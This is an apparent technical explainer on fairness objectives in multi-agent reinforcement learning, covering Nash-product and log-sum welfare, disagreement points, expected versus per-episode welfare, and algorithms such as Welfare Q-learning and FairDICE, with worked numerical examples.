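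Zero is sometimes the right disagreement point, meaning the return each agent gets if they fail to agree. In Stastny and colleagues' game where two agents must both choose B or both choose S, a mismatch gives both agents zero, so their raw returns are already gains over the disagreement point. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that researchers commonly rescale payoffs so that the disagreement point is zero. This is harmless if they have subtracted each agent's disagreement payoff, but not if they have only assumed that it was zero.

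When agents don't negotiate, a designer can use the return each would get by not taking part as its baseline. If a fishing boat that stays ashore gets zero, the products remain 16 and 10. If it has to pay mooring fees of 0.3 a day, its return is −3 and exploitation has the larger product, 52 to 49. The exploited boat now gains 4 by fishing and the other gains 13, which is proportionally less unequal than their returns of 1 and 10.

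*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) uses a baseline of this kind to train one model on several tasks. It treats each update to the model's parameters as a bargain between the tasks, with no change as the disagreement point. If the tasks' gradients are orthogonal, the solution scales them to the same length before adding them, so a task with large gradients doesn't dominate the update. But the baseline moves with every step, so only new gains count. Applied to agents, this method would ignore any lead that one agent had already built up, whereas multiplying total returns takes that lead into account.

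Another possible baseline is what the agents get when each learns selfishly. *Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels* (2015), which studies transmitters that interfere with one another, calls the choice of disagreement outcome a major problem and describes an equilibrium as the more common choice. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses an equilibrium as the baseline during training. Its competitive phase finds a Nash equilibrium between several objectives and records the loss on each. Its cooperative phase then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the improvements over those losses. This phase starts at the equilibrium, where every improvement is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so the optimiser first has to find a step that improves every objective.

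In the running game, selfish learning leads to (D, D), so the baseline is (2, 2). Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, for a product of 4. Exploitation is no longer eligible, because the exploited player gets 1, less than the 2 it would get without an agreement. The argument for (C, C) is stronger here than under raw returns, because it doesn't depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. A coin toss between the two exploitative outcomes is still eligible and does better than (C, C), with expected gains of 3.5 each and a product of 12.25.

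### Who could manipulate the zero point?

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which applies bargaining to combining parts of a neural network, notes that players often treat their disagreement point strategically, because a better fallback strengthens their position. If two agents split 10 units and both have a fallback of zero, each gets 5. If agent 1 can claim a fallback of 4, each agent gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 6, so the split becomes 7 and 3. Agent 1 could also get 7 by threatening to leave agent 2 with −4 if talks fail. Owners therefore have a reason to exaggerate if the designer lets them report their own fallbacks, and measuring the fallbacks instead may reward threats.

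A no-participation baseline is harder for an agent to change by how it plays, but the agent's owner can still overstate what it would earn elsewhere. Whoever controls the agents' alternatives can also influence which outcome has the largest product. For example, a harbour authority could raise mooring fees until exploitation had the largest product, without changing anything on the lake. The designer could do the same by redefining what counts as staying out.

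With a selfish-learning baseline, an agent can gain by being stubborn during the competitive phase. In Chicken, suppose driver 1 learns to stay on course and driver 2 learns to give way. Their returns are (7, 2), and neither can gain by changing alone. If these returns become the baseline, (6, 6) is ineligible because driver 1 would lose 1, and no other outcome gives driver 1 more than 7. Driver 1 has therefore secured its favourite outcome before bargaining begins. Even if neither driver acts strategically, a different random seed could lead to (2, 7), so the baseline would depend on which training run the designer used. The running game avoids this problem because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

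## Should the product use expected returns or the returns of each episode?

The return V_i is an average over all the episodes that a joint policy might produce. When outcomes are random, a designer can multiply these averages, or can instead calculate the welfare of each episode and average the results. Let G_i be agent i's return in a single episode, so that V_i = E[G_i]. For the sum, the order makes no difference, because expectation is linear:

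E[G_1 + ... + G_n] = V_1 + ... + V_n

For the product of two agents' returns, it usually does make a difference:

E[G_1 × G_2] = V_1 × V_2 + Cov(G_1, G_2)

The covariance is positive if the agents tend to do well in the same episodes and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly.

Much of the work on this choice comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one learner collects several kinds of reward. Researchers in that field call welfare computed from expected returns the "scalarised expected return" (SER), and welfare averaged over episodes the "expected scalarised return" (ESR). In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) observed that the difference had received little attention in settings with several agents.

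### One coin, two answers

In the running game, a central controller can toss a coin before each episode to choose between (D, C) and (C, D). Each agent's expected return is then 5.5, so the product of expected returns is 30.25, compared with 16 for (C, C). But every episode gives 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, so its product is 10. This is 20.25 less than the product of expected returns because the covariance of the two returns is −20.25. A designer would therefore choose the coin toss to maximise the product of expected returns, but (C, C) to maximise the average episode product.

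Agents that randomise independently gain much less, because they can't coordinate on who defects. If each plays D with probability p, each has an expected return of 4 + 3p − 5p². This is largest at p = 0.3, where each expects 4.45 and the product of expected returns is 19.8. Exactly one agent defects in only 42% of episodes, and both defect in 9%, whereas with the coin exactly one defects in every episode. The average episode product is 12.4, so a designer who maximises that average still prefers (C, C).

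*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a more extreme example. One policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher geometric mean of expected returns, 0.5, even though the geometric mean of the users' actual returns is zero in every episode. The paper maximises the expected value of each episode's welfare to avoid calling such a policy fair.

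The example also illustrates Jensen's inequality, which says that for any concave welfare function W,

E[W(G_1, ..., G_n)] ≤ W(V_1, ..., V_n)

The geometric mean and the log-sum are concave, so applying either one to expected returns gives a value at least as high as its average over episodes. This value can be much higher than the average, as the zero in the example shows.

In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated taxi on each version of the log-sum. The taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. When the objective was the expected log-sum of each episode's returns, the taxi consistently served both groups in the same episode. When the objective was the log-sum of expected returns, the taxi served only one group per episode, and which one varied randomly. In a maze with three objectives, training on the log-sum of expected returns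 produced higher average returns but much more variation between episodes.

Kim and colleagues also define objectives between the two. A parameter from 0 to 1 sets how much of the concave function applies to each episode's returns and how much to the averages. As the parameter increased, episodes in which the taxi served only one group gradually appeared. In the running game, (C, C) is best when the parameter is below about 0.365, and the coin is best above that.

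### The product, its root and its logarithm can disagree

The product, the geometric mean and the log-sum rank fixed returns in the same order, but their averages over episodes can rank policies differently. Each row below except the first has two equally likely outcomes.

| Episode returns | Product of expected returns | Average product | Average geometric mean | Average log-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
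| (4, 4) for certain | 16 | 16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| (1, 1) or (6, 6) | 12.25 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 1.79 |
| (1, 1) or (8, 8) | 20.25 | 32.5 | 4.5 | 2.08 |
| (10, 1) or (1, 10) | 30.25 | 10 | 3.16 | 2.30 |
| (10, 10) or (1, 1) | 30.25 | 50.5 | 5.5 | 2.30 |

In each of the first three rows, the agents get equal returns in every episode, so fairness between them doesn't affect the comparison. The second row's products, 1 and 36, average more than the first row's certain 16, but its average geometric mean and log-sum are lower. In the third row, the average geometric mean is also higher than for the certain outcome, and only the average log-sum is lower.

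These differences are about risk. If both agents get x, the product is x², the geometric mean is x and the log-sum is 2 log x. Averaging x² rewards variation across episodes, averaging x ignores it and averaging log x penalises it. The raw product rewards variation more strongly as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, an even chance of 4.3 each or nothing each has a higher average product than a guaranteed 4 each. Few designers would want that much risk, so the raw product is a poor choice for averaging over episodes.

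The log-sum has a different weakness. Because it adds a separate term for each agent, its average is

E[log G_1] + ... + E[log G_n]

which depends on each agent's own chances but not on how the agents' luck is related. It therefore gives the last two rows the same score, although one agent always loses out in the first of them and both always share the same fate in the second. The average geometric mean does distinguish them, at 3.16 and 5.5. A designer who dislikes the coin because it makes the agents unequal in every episode should average the geometric mean, while one who dislikes it because each agent faces a large risk can average the log-sum.

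### Taking logarithms at every step

An episode usually has many steps, which gives the designer a third option. Suppose the agents play the running game twice in one episode. If they take turns exploiting each other, each gets 10 + 1 = 11. If they cooperate twice, each gets 8. Turn-taking has the larger product, 121 against 64. Because nothing is random, averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result.

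But the answer changes if the designer sums the logs of the agents' rewards in each round and then adds up the rounds. Turn-taking then scores 2 log 10, or about 4.61, and cooperation scores 2 log 16, or about 5.55. The per-round objective doesn't account for the second round making up for the first.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when per-step utility is appropriate. The risk of injury in a car crash rises steeply with the force of impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one heavy collision, so it makes sense to assess each impact separately. The same reasoning doesn't apply to agents that accumulate money or food, because a later gain can compensate for an earlier loss. Per-step logarithms are also impractical when rewards are rare, because the log-sum is undefined for any step in which one agent collects an apple and the others collect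 nothing.

Mertens and colleagues compare the three timescales in a simulated workplace. Three employees of different skill levels rotate among three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and each episode lasts 30 days. The harm to each employee follows an S-shaped curve, centred on a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month. When utility was computed for each day, the employees mostly stayed at the tasks that matched their skill. The most skilled employee's average dose on the most toxic task is 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to about 525 over the month. When utility was computed for each month, the employees switched tasks and all stayed close to 400. When utility was computed from average monthly doses, the policy protected the two more skilled employees and repeatedly exposed the third.

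That sacrifice depends on the S-shaped curve, which flattens at high doses, so further exposure does little harm to someone already far above the threshold. The log-sum gives no such incentive, since an agent's marginal weight keeps rising as its return falls. The experiment therefore shows that the timescale can change the policy, but not that using averages generally leads to sacrifice.

Long episodes can reduce the conflict between averaging before and after multiplying. If the two fishing boats alternate between greedy and modest days, with γ = 0.9, the boat that starts greedy gets a return of about 5.74 and the other gets about 5.26. The product of these returns is about 30.2, almost as high as the coin's 30.25, and the boats get these returns in every episode.

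### Why fairness within an episode needs memory

The controller needs memory to take turns. If it tosses a new coin in each of two rounds, half of all episodes end with returns of (11, 11) and the other half with (20, 2) or (2, 20), so the average product is 80.5. A controller that stores the outcome of the first round and reverses the roles in the second gets a product of 121 every time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this kind of memory because past rewards add a fixed amount to the final total, so they don't change which action is best from a given state. When the objective is the product of an episode's returns, past rewards change how much each future reward adds to the product. If agent 1 enters the running game with 2 units already, (C, C) leads to totals of (6, 4), with a product of 24, while (C, D) leads to (3, 10), with a product of 30. The best outcome now has agent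 2 exploiting agent 1. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example with a larger gap. Future rewards of (1, 1) have a higher product than (10, 0) on their own, but if past rewards are (0, 10), the final products are 11 and 100 respectively.

Policies without memory can do very badly. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a random one of n users first gets 1 unit. The learner then gives 1 unit to every user except one. If it remembers who got the first unit, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends up with 1. If it can't remember, it leaves out the right user only 1/n of the time. In all other episodes, someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is zero, so the geometric mean averages 1/n across episodes.

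The product of expected returns doesn't reveal this failure. If the learner leaves out a user at random, each user's expected return is 1/n + (n − 1)/n = 1, so the product is also 1. With ten users, the policy looks perfect even though it leaves someone with nothing in 90% of episodes.

Fortunately, the learner doesn't have to remember everything that happened. Peng and colleagues prove that three things are enough for an optimal choice: the current state s, the vector A of rewards accumulated so far and the number of steps left, t. Without discounting, the highest expected welfare from that point is

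U(s, A, t) = max over actions a of E[U(s′, A + r(s, a), t − 1)]

where r(s, a) is the vector of new rewards and s′ is the next state. With no steps left, U is the welfare of A. This is the usual recursive equation for reinforcement learning, except that accumulated rewards are now part of the state.

### How much of the past should a controller remember?

Accumulated rewards can take more values as an episode continues, and Kumar and Yeoh show how quickly the number of possible combinations across agents grows. If each of ten agents gets at most 1 unit per step and the controller rounds totals to whole units, each agent has about 100 possible totals after 100 steps, which gives about 10²⁰ combinations. After 10,000 steps, there are about 10⁴⁰.

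They propose that the controller gradually forget. At each step, it multiplies its record of agent i's past utility by a discount factor γ_p between 0 and 1, then adds the new utility:

new record = γ_p × old record + new utility

If utilities are at most 1, the record never exceeds 1 / (1 − γ_p), however long the episode lasts. For γ_p = 0.9, this limit is 10, and an event's weight halves in about 6.6 steps. For γ_p = 0.99, the limit is 100, and the weight halves in about 69 steps. Past events have no weight when γ_p = 0 and equal weight when γ_p = 1.

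Kumar and Yeoh also offer an ethical reason to discount the past, based on research showing that people give less weight to older events when they judge fairness. Suppose Alice receives resources alone for ten steps and then Bob arrives. A controller with perfect memory might give Bob everything until he catches up, which could seem unfair to Alice. Discounting shortens this period. But it also reduces the weight of real injustices, so a controller with a short memory may not compensate an agent that did badly early on.

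Kumar and Yeoh tested the memory methods on the allocator described earlier, which gives two resources per step to two of ten agents. Eight agents value a resource at a random amount between 0 and 1, and two advantaged agents always value it at 0.8 or more. The allocator's inputs are the current values and its record of past utilities. Its reward is 90% change in welfare and 10% immediate utility. They trained it for a million steps with several values of γ_p, using episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps and ten random seeds for each setting. They measured inequality using the agents' true, undiscounted totals.

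Without memory, the allocator learned to pick the two advantaged agents almost every time. Perfect memory worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps but did worse in longer ones, and at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than no memory. Discounted memory kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. With the log-sum, γ_p = 0.9 was enough, but the allocator needed 0.99 when welfare was the lowest agent's utility, probably because its reward then changed only when it helped the worst-off agent.

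Perfect memory may still work in long episodes with more training. A million training steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the poor performers seemed to be catching up when training ended. The log-sum runs may also have done poorly because, with perfect memory, the fairness part of the reward shrinks as totals grow, while the part for immediate utility stays the same size. Adding half a unit raises the logarithm of a total of 5 by about 0.095, but it raises the logarithm of 500 by only 0.001. The runs that used the minimum don't have this problem, yet perfect memory failed there too, which suggests that the growing record does make learning harder.

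### Why episode welfare is hard to maximise

Even a controller that knows exactly how the environment works may be unable to find the best policy in a reasonable time. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that maximising the expected geometric mean is APX-hard. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) explains that an APX-hard problem has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Efficient algorithms therefore cannot be guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

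The proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a reinforcement learning problem. Each of m items becomes a state, and the learner visits the states in order. In each state, it chooses which user gets that state's item, and that user's reward is the item's value to them. After m steps, each user's return is the total value of their items. An efficient method for finding nearly optimal policies would therefore also find nearly optimal divisions.

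*APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (Lee, 2015) had already shown that finding nearly optimal divisions of items is hard. The proof converts a known hard problem, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them, into a problem of dividing items. The item problem is deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from randomness.

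Dividing items between two heirs who agree on what each item is worth shows how the two objectives differ. If the items can be split into two sets of equal value, that split has the largest product, but finding out whether such a split exists is a classic hard problem when there are many items. If only expected returns matter, the controller can toss a coin for each item, so both heirs have the same expected total, although one might receive almost everything. These lotteries effectively make the items divisible. According to *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023), an efficient method for maximising the product with divisible goods has existed since 1959. A central controller that knows the environment can also efficiently compute the policy that maximises the product of expected returns.

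Lee's hardness result leaves room for close approximations. It rules out efficient algorithms that guarantee a solution within a factor of about 1.00008 of the best geometric mean, but not ones that always get within 1%. The best guarantee for dividing goods at the time was a factor of 2.889. The result also applies only when the number of users grows with the problem. For any fixed number of users, efficient algorithms can get as close to the optimal division as desired.

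Peng and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to policies for a fixed number of users by rounding accumulated rewards to a grid. The computation required grows rapidly with the number of users. If each user can have 100 totals, there are 10,000 combinations for two users and 10 billion for five. The guarantee requires a welfare function that doesn't change too abruptly. Their version of the log-sum therefore adds 1 to each return before taking the logarithm, which moves the zero point.

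### When does each order make sense?

One consideration is how many episodes the same agents will share. Suppose the controller tosses a new coin in each of N episodes, and we average each agent's returns over those episodes before multiplying. In the running game, the expected product is

30.25 − 20.25 / N

This is 10 for one episode, 20.1 for two and 30.05 for a hundred. With two or more episodes, the coin beats mutual cooperation, which scores 16. If the same two companies own the agents through hundreds of episodes, the expected returns are a good guide to what the companies will get. But if each episode affects two new people, the one who loses the coin toss gets no compensation later.

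Rădulescu and colleagues make a similar distinction between commuters. One wants to stay within a monthly travel budget and arrive on time at least 75% of the time, so averages matter. Another can't be late on any day, so each trip matters separately. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and cares about its result, not the average result. They also note that the right period can lie between a single episode and the long run, as when a health effect depends on exposure over about three monthly schedules.

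The strongest argument for using expected returns is that everyone may prefer the policy this selects. Before the coin toss, both agents expect 5.5 instead of 4, so a designer who insists on (C, C) overrules a unanimous preference. After the toss, one agent would rather have had (C, C). Mongin and Pivato describe this as a difference between *ex ante* preferences, held before uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post* preferences, held afterwards. Mandal and Gan's axioms also support the product of expected returns, not the average of the episodes' products.

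However, a higher expected return doesn't guarantee that the agents prefer the coin. If each values a return of x at log x, the coin is worth about 1.15 to each of them and (C, C) about 1.39, so both prefer (C, C). The expected log-sum is then a sum of expected utilities, which is the form that Harsanyi's theorem supports. The designer isn't overruling anyone, and the logarithm describes how much the agents value their returns rather than expressing a separate concern for equality.

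Any rule based on the product must settle whether to judge welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proves that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it also meets a linearity condition concerning this timing. Replacing linearity with concavity and adding independence of irrelevant alternatives also allows the egalitarian rule, but still excludes Nash's product rule.

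Expected episode welfare has a practical advantage if the controller recalculates its plan partway through an episode. The state includes the rewards accumulated so far, so an optimal plan remains optimal throughout the episode. A controller that maximises the product of expected returns may have to keep to a plan that it would no longer choose if it recalculated, as in Epstein and Segal's health lottery.

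## How can agents learn to maximise the product, and at what cost?

A controller that maximises the sum can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, because the agents' rewards add up to a single reward. No fixed reward can represent the product in this way. A controller can still find the policy with the largest product of expected returns if it knows how the environment works, and it can learn a good policy if it doesn't. But the calculation differs from the one for the sum, and learning can take much more data when an agent's return is close to zero.

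### Why the sum needs only one reward

Suppose an episode has H steps and a central controller chooses every action. Let V_h(s) be the largest total return that the agents can expect from state s at step h onwards. Ju and colleagues write the Bellman equation for the sum as

V_h(s) = max over actions a of { r_1(s, a) + ... + r_n(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state and V is zero after the last step. The controller starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, choosing the best action in each state. It can consider each state separately because returns collected elsewhere only add a constant to the total.

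The same procedure fails for the product of expected returns. Suppose the controller starts in state X or state Y with equal probability and makes one choice there. In either state it can give the agents returns of (4, 4). The alternative is (10, 1) in X and (1, 10) in Y. Choosing the largest product in each state means choosing (4, 4) every time, because 16 is more than 10. Each agent's expected return is then 4, and the product of expected returns is 16. If the controller chooses the unequal option in both states, each agent's expected return is 5.5 and the product is 30.25.

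The best action in X depends on what happens in Y, even though no episode visits both states. If Y always gave rewards of (10, 1), the controller should choose (4, 4) in X, for expected returns of (7, 2.5) and a product of 17.5. Choosing (10, 1) in X as well would give a product of 10. A controller that maximises the sum would choose (10, 1) in X whatever the rewards in Y.

### Planning with occupancy measures

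Since the controller can't treat states separately, it has to choose its behaviour in all of them at once. The standard tool for this is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the state at step h is s and the controller takes action a. Then

V_i = sum over all h, s and a of r_i(s, a) × q_h(s, a)

If a policy has a 30% chance of taking an action that gives agent 1 a reward of 2, that action contributes 0.6 to V_1. Returns depend on the policy's action probabilities in a complicated way, because an early action affects which states come later, but they are linear in q.

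Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The values of q can't be negative, and at the first step they must match the starting state. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

sum over a of q_{h+1}(s′, a) = sum over s and a of p(s′ | s, a) × q_h(s, a)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. These constraints are linear too. The controller therefore has to maximise log V_1 + ... + log V_n, a concave function of q, over a convex set. Such a problem has no false peaks, and standard solvers handle it in polynomial time. The solution also gives the policy: in state s at step h, take action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b.

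Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, work through an example with one state and two actions. The first action pays two objectives (1, 4) and the second pays (3, 1). If the controller takes the first action with probability q, the returns are 3 − 2q and 1 + 3q. Setting the slope of the log-sum to zero gives

3 / (1 + 3q) = 2 / (3 − 2q)

so q = 7/12, or about 0.583. The returns are about 1.83 and 2.75, with a product of 5.04, compared with 4 and 3 for the two actions on their own. The sum is largest when the controller always takes the first action.

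The example also shows why a designer can't just find the right weights and then train on a weighted sum. At the best policy, the marginal weights are 1/1.83 and 1/2.75, or about 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights, the first action is worth 0.545 + 4 × 0.364 = 2 and the second is worth 3 × 0.545 + 0.364 = 2. Every policy therefore has the same weighted sum, so a learner that maximises it won't reliably find the 7/12 mixture. The running game has the same problem. The best coin toss gives each player 5.5, so the weights are equal, and a learner with equal weights scores just as well by letting the same player exploit the other every time.

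Occupancy measures are practical only in small environments, because the program has a variable for every combination of step, state and action. If the controller chooses a separate action for each agent, the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. Maximising the sum has the same problem.

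### The log-sum policy gradient

In large environments, the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training repeatedly changes θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient and written ∇. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-sum is

∇V_1 / V_1 + ... + ∇V_n / V_n

Ju and colleagues estimate each ∇V_i with a standard formula based on the returns in sampled episodes. An equivalent and usually less noisy version uses advantages. Agent i's advantage A_i(s, a) is how much more return it can expect if the controller takes action a in state s than if the controller follows its policy as usual. For episodes without discounting,

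∇V_i = E[ sum over steps of A_i(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s, and moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. Substituting this into the log-sum gradient gives

E[ sum over steps of (A_1 / V_1 + ... + A_n / V_n) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The fair advantage in brackets divides each agent's advantage by its expected return and adds the results. Training to maximise the sum of returns uses A_1 + ... + A_n instead. V_i is agent i's expected return over the whole episode, so the weight 1/V_i on its advantage is the same at every step.

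Suppose two agents have expected returns of 20 and 2, and an action has advantages of +3 for the first agent and −1 for the second. The sum of the advantages is +2, so training on the sum makes the action more likely. The fair advantage is

3/20 − 1/2 = −0.35

so training on the log-sum makes it less likely. The first agent would gain 15% of its return, but the second would lose 50%. The first agent's advantage would have to exceed 10 to justify the second agent's loss of 1.

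These weights change during training. If the two returns later reach 10 and 8, the same advantages give 3/10 − 1/8 = 0.175, and training on the log-sum now encourages the action. An agent that falls behind gets more weight until it catches up, without any change to the rewards.

A designer could also follow the gradient of the product itself. This is the log-sum gradient multiplied by V_1 × ... × V_n, so it points in the same direction but has a different length. With returns of 20 and 2, the multiplier is 40, so the −0.35 becomes −14. Taking the logarithm removes this multiplier, which would be about 10 trillion for ten agents with returns of 20 each and would change greatly during training.

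### Noisy weights and conflicting agents

The learner has to estimate each V_i from a batch of episodes, and dividing by an estimate introduces a bias. Suppose an agent's return is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so V_i = 2 and the correct weight, 1/V_i, is 0.5. If the learner estimates V_i from one episode, the weight is 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.667. With two episodes per batch the average is 0.583, and with a hundred it is about 0.501. Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, but it is a ratio of two sample averages, and such ratios are usually biased.

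The bias matters most when an agent's rewards are rare. If an agent gets 10 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others, V_i is 1. About 12% of batches of 20 episodes will contain no reward for that agent, and the learner will then divide by zero. Averaging over several batches helps, but the older batches come from an older policy.

A return close to zero also magnifies errors in the estimated advantages. Suppose two agents have expected returns of 20 and 0.01. An advantage of 3 for the first agent contributes 0.15 to the fair advantage, while an estimation error of 0.1 for the second contributes 10, so most of the update comes from the error.

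Another difficulty is that agents' advantages partly cancel when they have opposite signs. In the example with returns of 20 and 2, the contributions are 0.15 and −0.5, and adding them cancels nearly half of their combined size. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of cancellation in simulated control tasks with several objectives. The gradients for different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding the weighted advantages cancelled up to 65% of their total size.

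Designers should want some cancellation, because an action that helps one agent and hurts another may not be worth encouraging. Ambadkar and colleagues identify a problem involving proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training algorithm that limits how far an update can change the probability of an action. With a limit of 20%, for example, the learner has no further reason to reduce the probability of an action with a negative advantage once that probability has fallen by 20%.

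With a fair advantage of −0.35, ordinary PPO therefore stops lowering the action's probability once it has fallen by 20%, but does nothing to raise it if it has already fallen further. Ambadkar and colleagues apply the limit to each objective separately and then add the results. Past the limit, the second agent's −0.5 no longer has any effect, but the first agent's +0.15 still does, and it raises the probability again. The two methods give the same gradient as long as the change stays within the limit.

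In experiments by Ambadkar and colleagues, returning to the usual order reduced a measure of the trained behaviours' quality and variety by 60% for a simulated humanoid, but by only 5% for a simpler hopping robot. They also warn that nonlinear objectives can cause instability when objectives conflict. Their method uses weighted sums throughout, so the cancellation they measured isn't evidence that the logarithm destabilises PPO. A designer could apply their ordering to the log-sum by using 1/V_i as the weights, but small returns would still make those weights noisy.

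### Welfare Q-learning

The methods above maximise the log-sum of expected returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces Welfare Q-learning, an algorithm for expected episode welfare. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate of the future return for each state and action. In Welfare Q-learning, each entry Q(s, a) is a list with one estimate per user. The learner also keeps a running list, R, of the discounted rewards each user has received so far in the episode.

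At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It usually chooses the action with the highest welfare for R + γ^c Q(s, a), where c is the number of steps already taken. Occasionally it tries a random action.
2. It observes the list of rewards r and the next state s′, and finds the action a* in s′ whose estimated future return has the highest welfare on its own.
3. It updates the table, using a learning rate η:

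Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

4. It adds γ^c r to R.

The learner takes past rewards into account when it acts, but not when it picks a* for the update. This keeps the table small, because it doesn't need a separate entry for every possible R, but it can lead the learner to choose a worse action. In Peng and colleagues' earlier example, past rewards are (0, 10) and the choice is between (1, 1) and (10, 0). Suppose action A leads to that choice, while action B pays (2, 2) immediately and ends the episode. Because the update ignores past rewards, the table stores (1, 1) as the future return from A. The learner therefore estimates a product of 11 from A and 24 from B, and chooses B. If it had chosen A, it would then have taken (10, 0) and reached a product of 100.

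The paper doesn't guarantee that the learned policy is optimal, which is unsurprising because episode welfare is hard to maximise. It does argue that the table converges, because each update, on average, brings any two tables closer together by a factor of γ. This contraction can fail when two actions have nearly equal products. Suppose one table values the two actions in s′ at (10, 1) and (1, 10.1), and another values them at (10.1, 1) and (1, 10). Corresponding values differ by at most 0.1, but maximising the product selects (1, 10.1) from the first table and (10.1, 1) from the second, and these differ by 9.1 for each agent. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a learner that keeps switching between nearly equal options.

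The experiments were more encouraging. In one, a taxi on a grid earned rewards for serving passengers on several routes, with one user per route. The paper compares Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives: the best fixed weights found by search, a policy that served one route for a set time and then switched to the next, and a learner that used the same table but ignored past rewards. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average geometric mean and the second-highest total. Fixed weights gave the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Switching routes came close to Welfare Q-learning, but only after a separate search found the best interval, 227 steps.

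In a second environment, a learner collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random places. Switching between objectives worked less well, because it meant walking past nearby resources of the wrong kind. The learner with fixed weights mostly neglected swords. When the experimenters raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems instead. Welfare Q-learning collected about the same mix after this change, as expected, because multiplying one reward by a constant doesn't change which policy maximises the product. It learned more slowly as the number of users grew, perhaps because each additional user adds another number to every entry in the table.

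### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes trial and error is too expensive or dangerous, and the learner has only a record of past behaviour. FairDICE is designed to maximise welfare in this setting, called offline reinforcement learning. It uses the concave program described above but adds a penalty, with strength β, for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from those in the dataset. Without the penalty, the learner might choose actions that look good only because the dataset contains few examples of them.

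Kim and colleagues also need to avoid taking the logarithm of an average that they can only estimate from samples, so they introduce a separate variable k_i for each return and require it to equal V_i. Enforcing this requirement gives each objective a weight, and for the log-sum the best weight is 1/k_i. FairDICE learns these weights along with the policy, so it needs only one extra number per objective.

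The penalty also removes the tie that made fixed weights useless in the two-action example. Suppose the dataset contains the first action 70% of the time and β is 1. The best policy then takes the first action with probability 0.661, between the dataset's 0.7 and the 0.583 that maximises the product. Training on the penalised weighted sum with the weights fixed at their learned values, about 0.596 and 0.335, would produce the same policy. But finding those weights by trial and error would mean training many policies, especially with many objectives.

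Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a small building with four rooms and three goals, each counting towards a different objective. The dataset came from 300 episodes of random movement.

| Policy | Log-sum | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | −16.10 | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained on the sum | −17.33 | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained on the log-sum | −10.77 | 0.082 | 0.996 |

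Jain's index is the square of the total return divided by n times the sum of the squared returns, where n is the number of agents. It equals 1 when all returns are equal. Training on the log-sum gave almost equal returns and a total return only about 5% below the highest. Training on the sum more than tripled the total compared with random movement, but it lowered the log-sum because the policy favoured the nearest goal.

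Kim and colleagues also tested FairDICE on simulated robots that have to balance objectives such as speed and energy use. It appeared to match or beat methods that had searched through many fixed weights, and it seemed to work equally well across a wide range of β.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce these findings. They confirmed the results in the small environments after obtaining the original code, but found an error in the program for the robot tasks. FairDICE is supposed to imitate the actions in the dataset with different weights, copying the useful ones more closely. The program instead multiplied every weight by every action's score and added up the results. If two actions have weights 2 and 0 and scores x and y, the total should be 2x, but the program calculated 2x + 2y + 0x + 0y, which treats the actions equally. The policies it trained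 therefore simply imitated the dataset, and β had no effect on them. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error and were preparing a revision, which had not appeared when Adema and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

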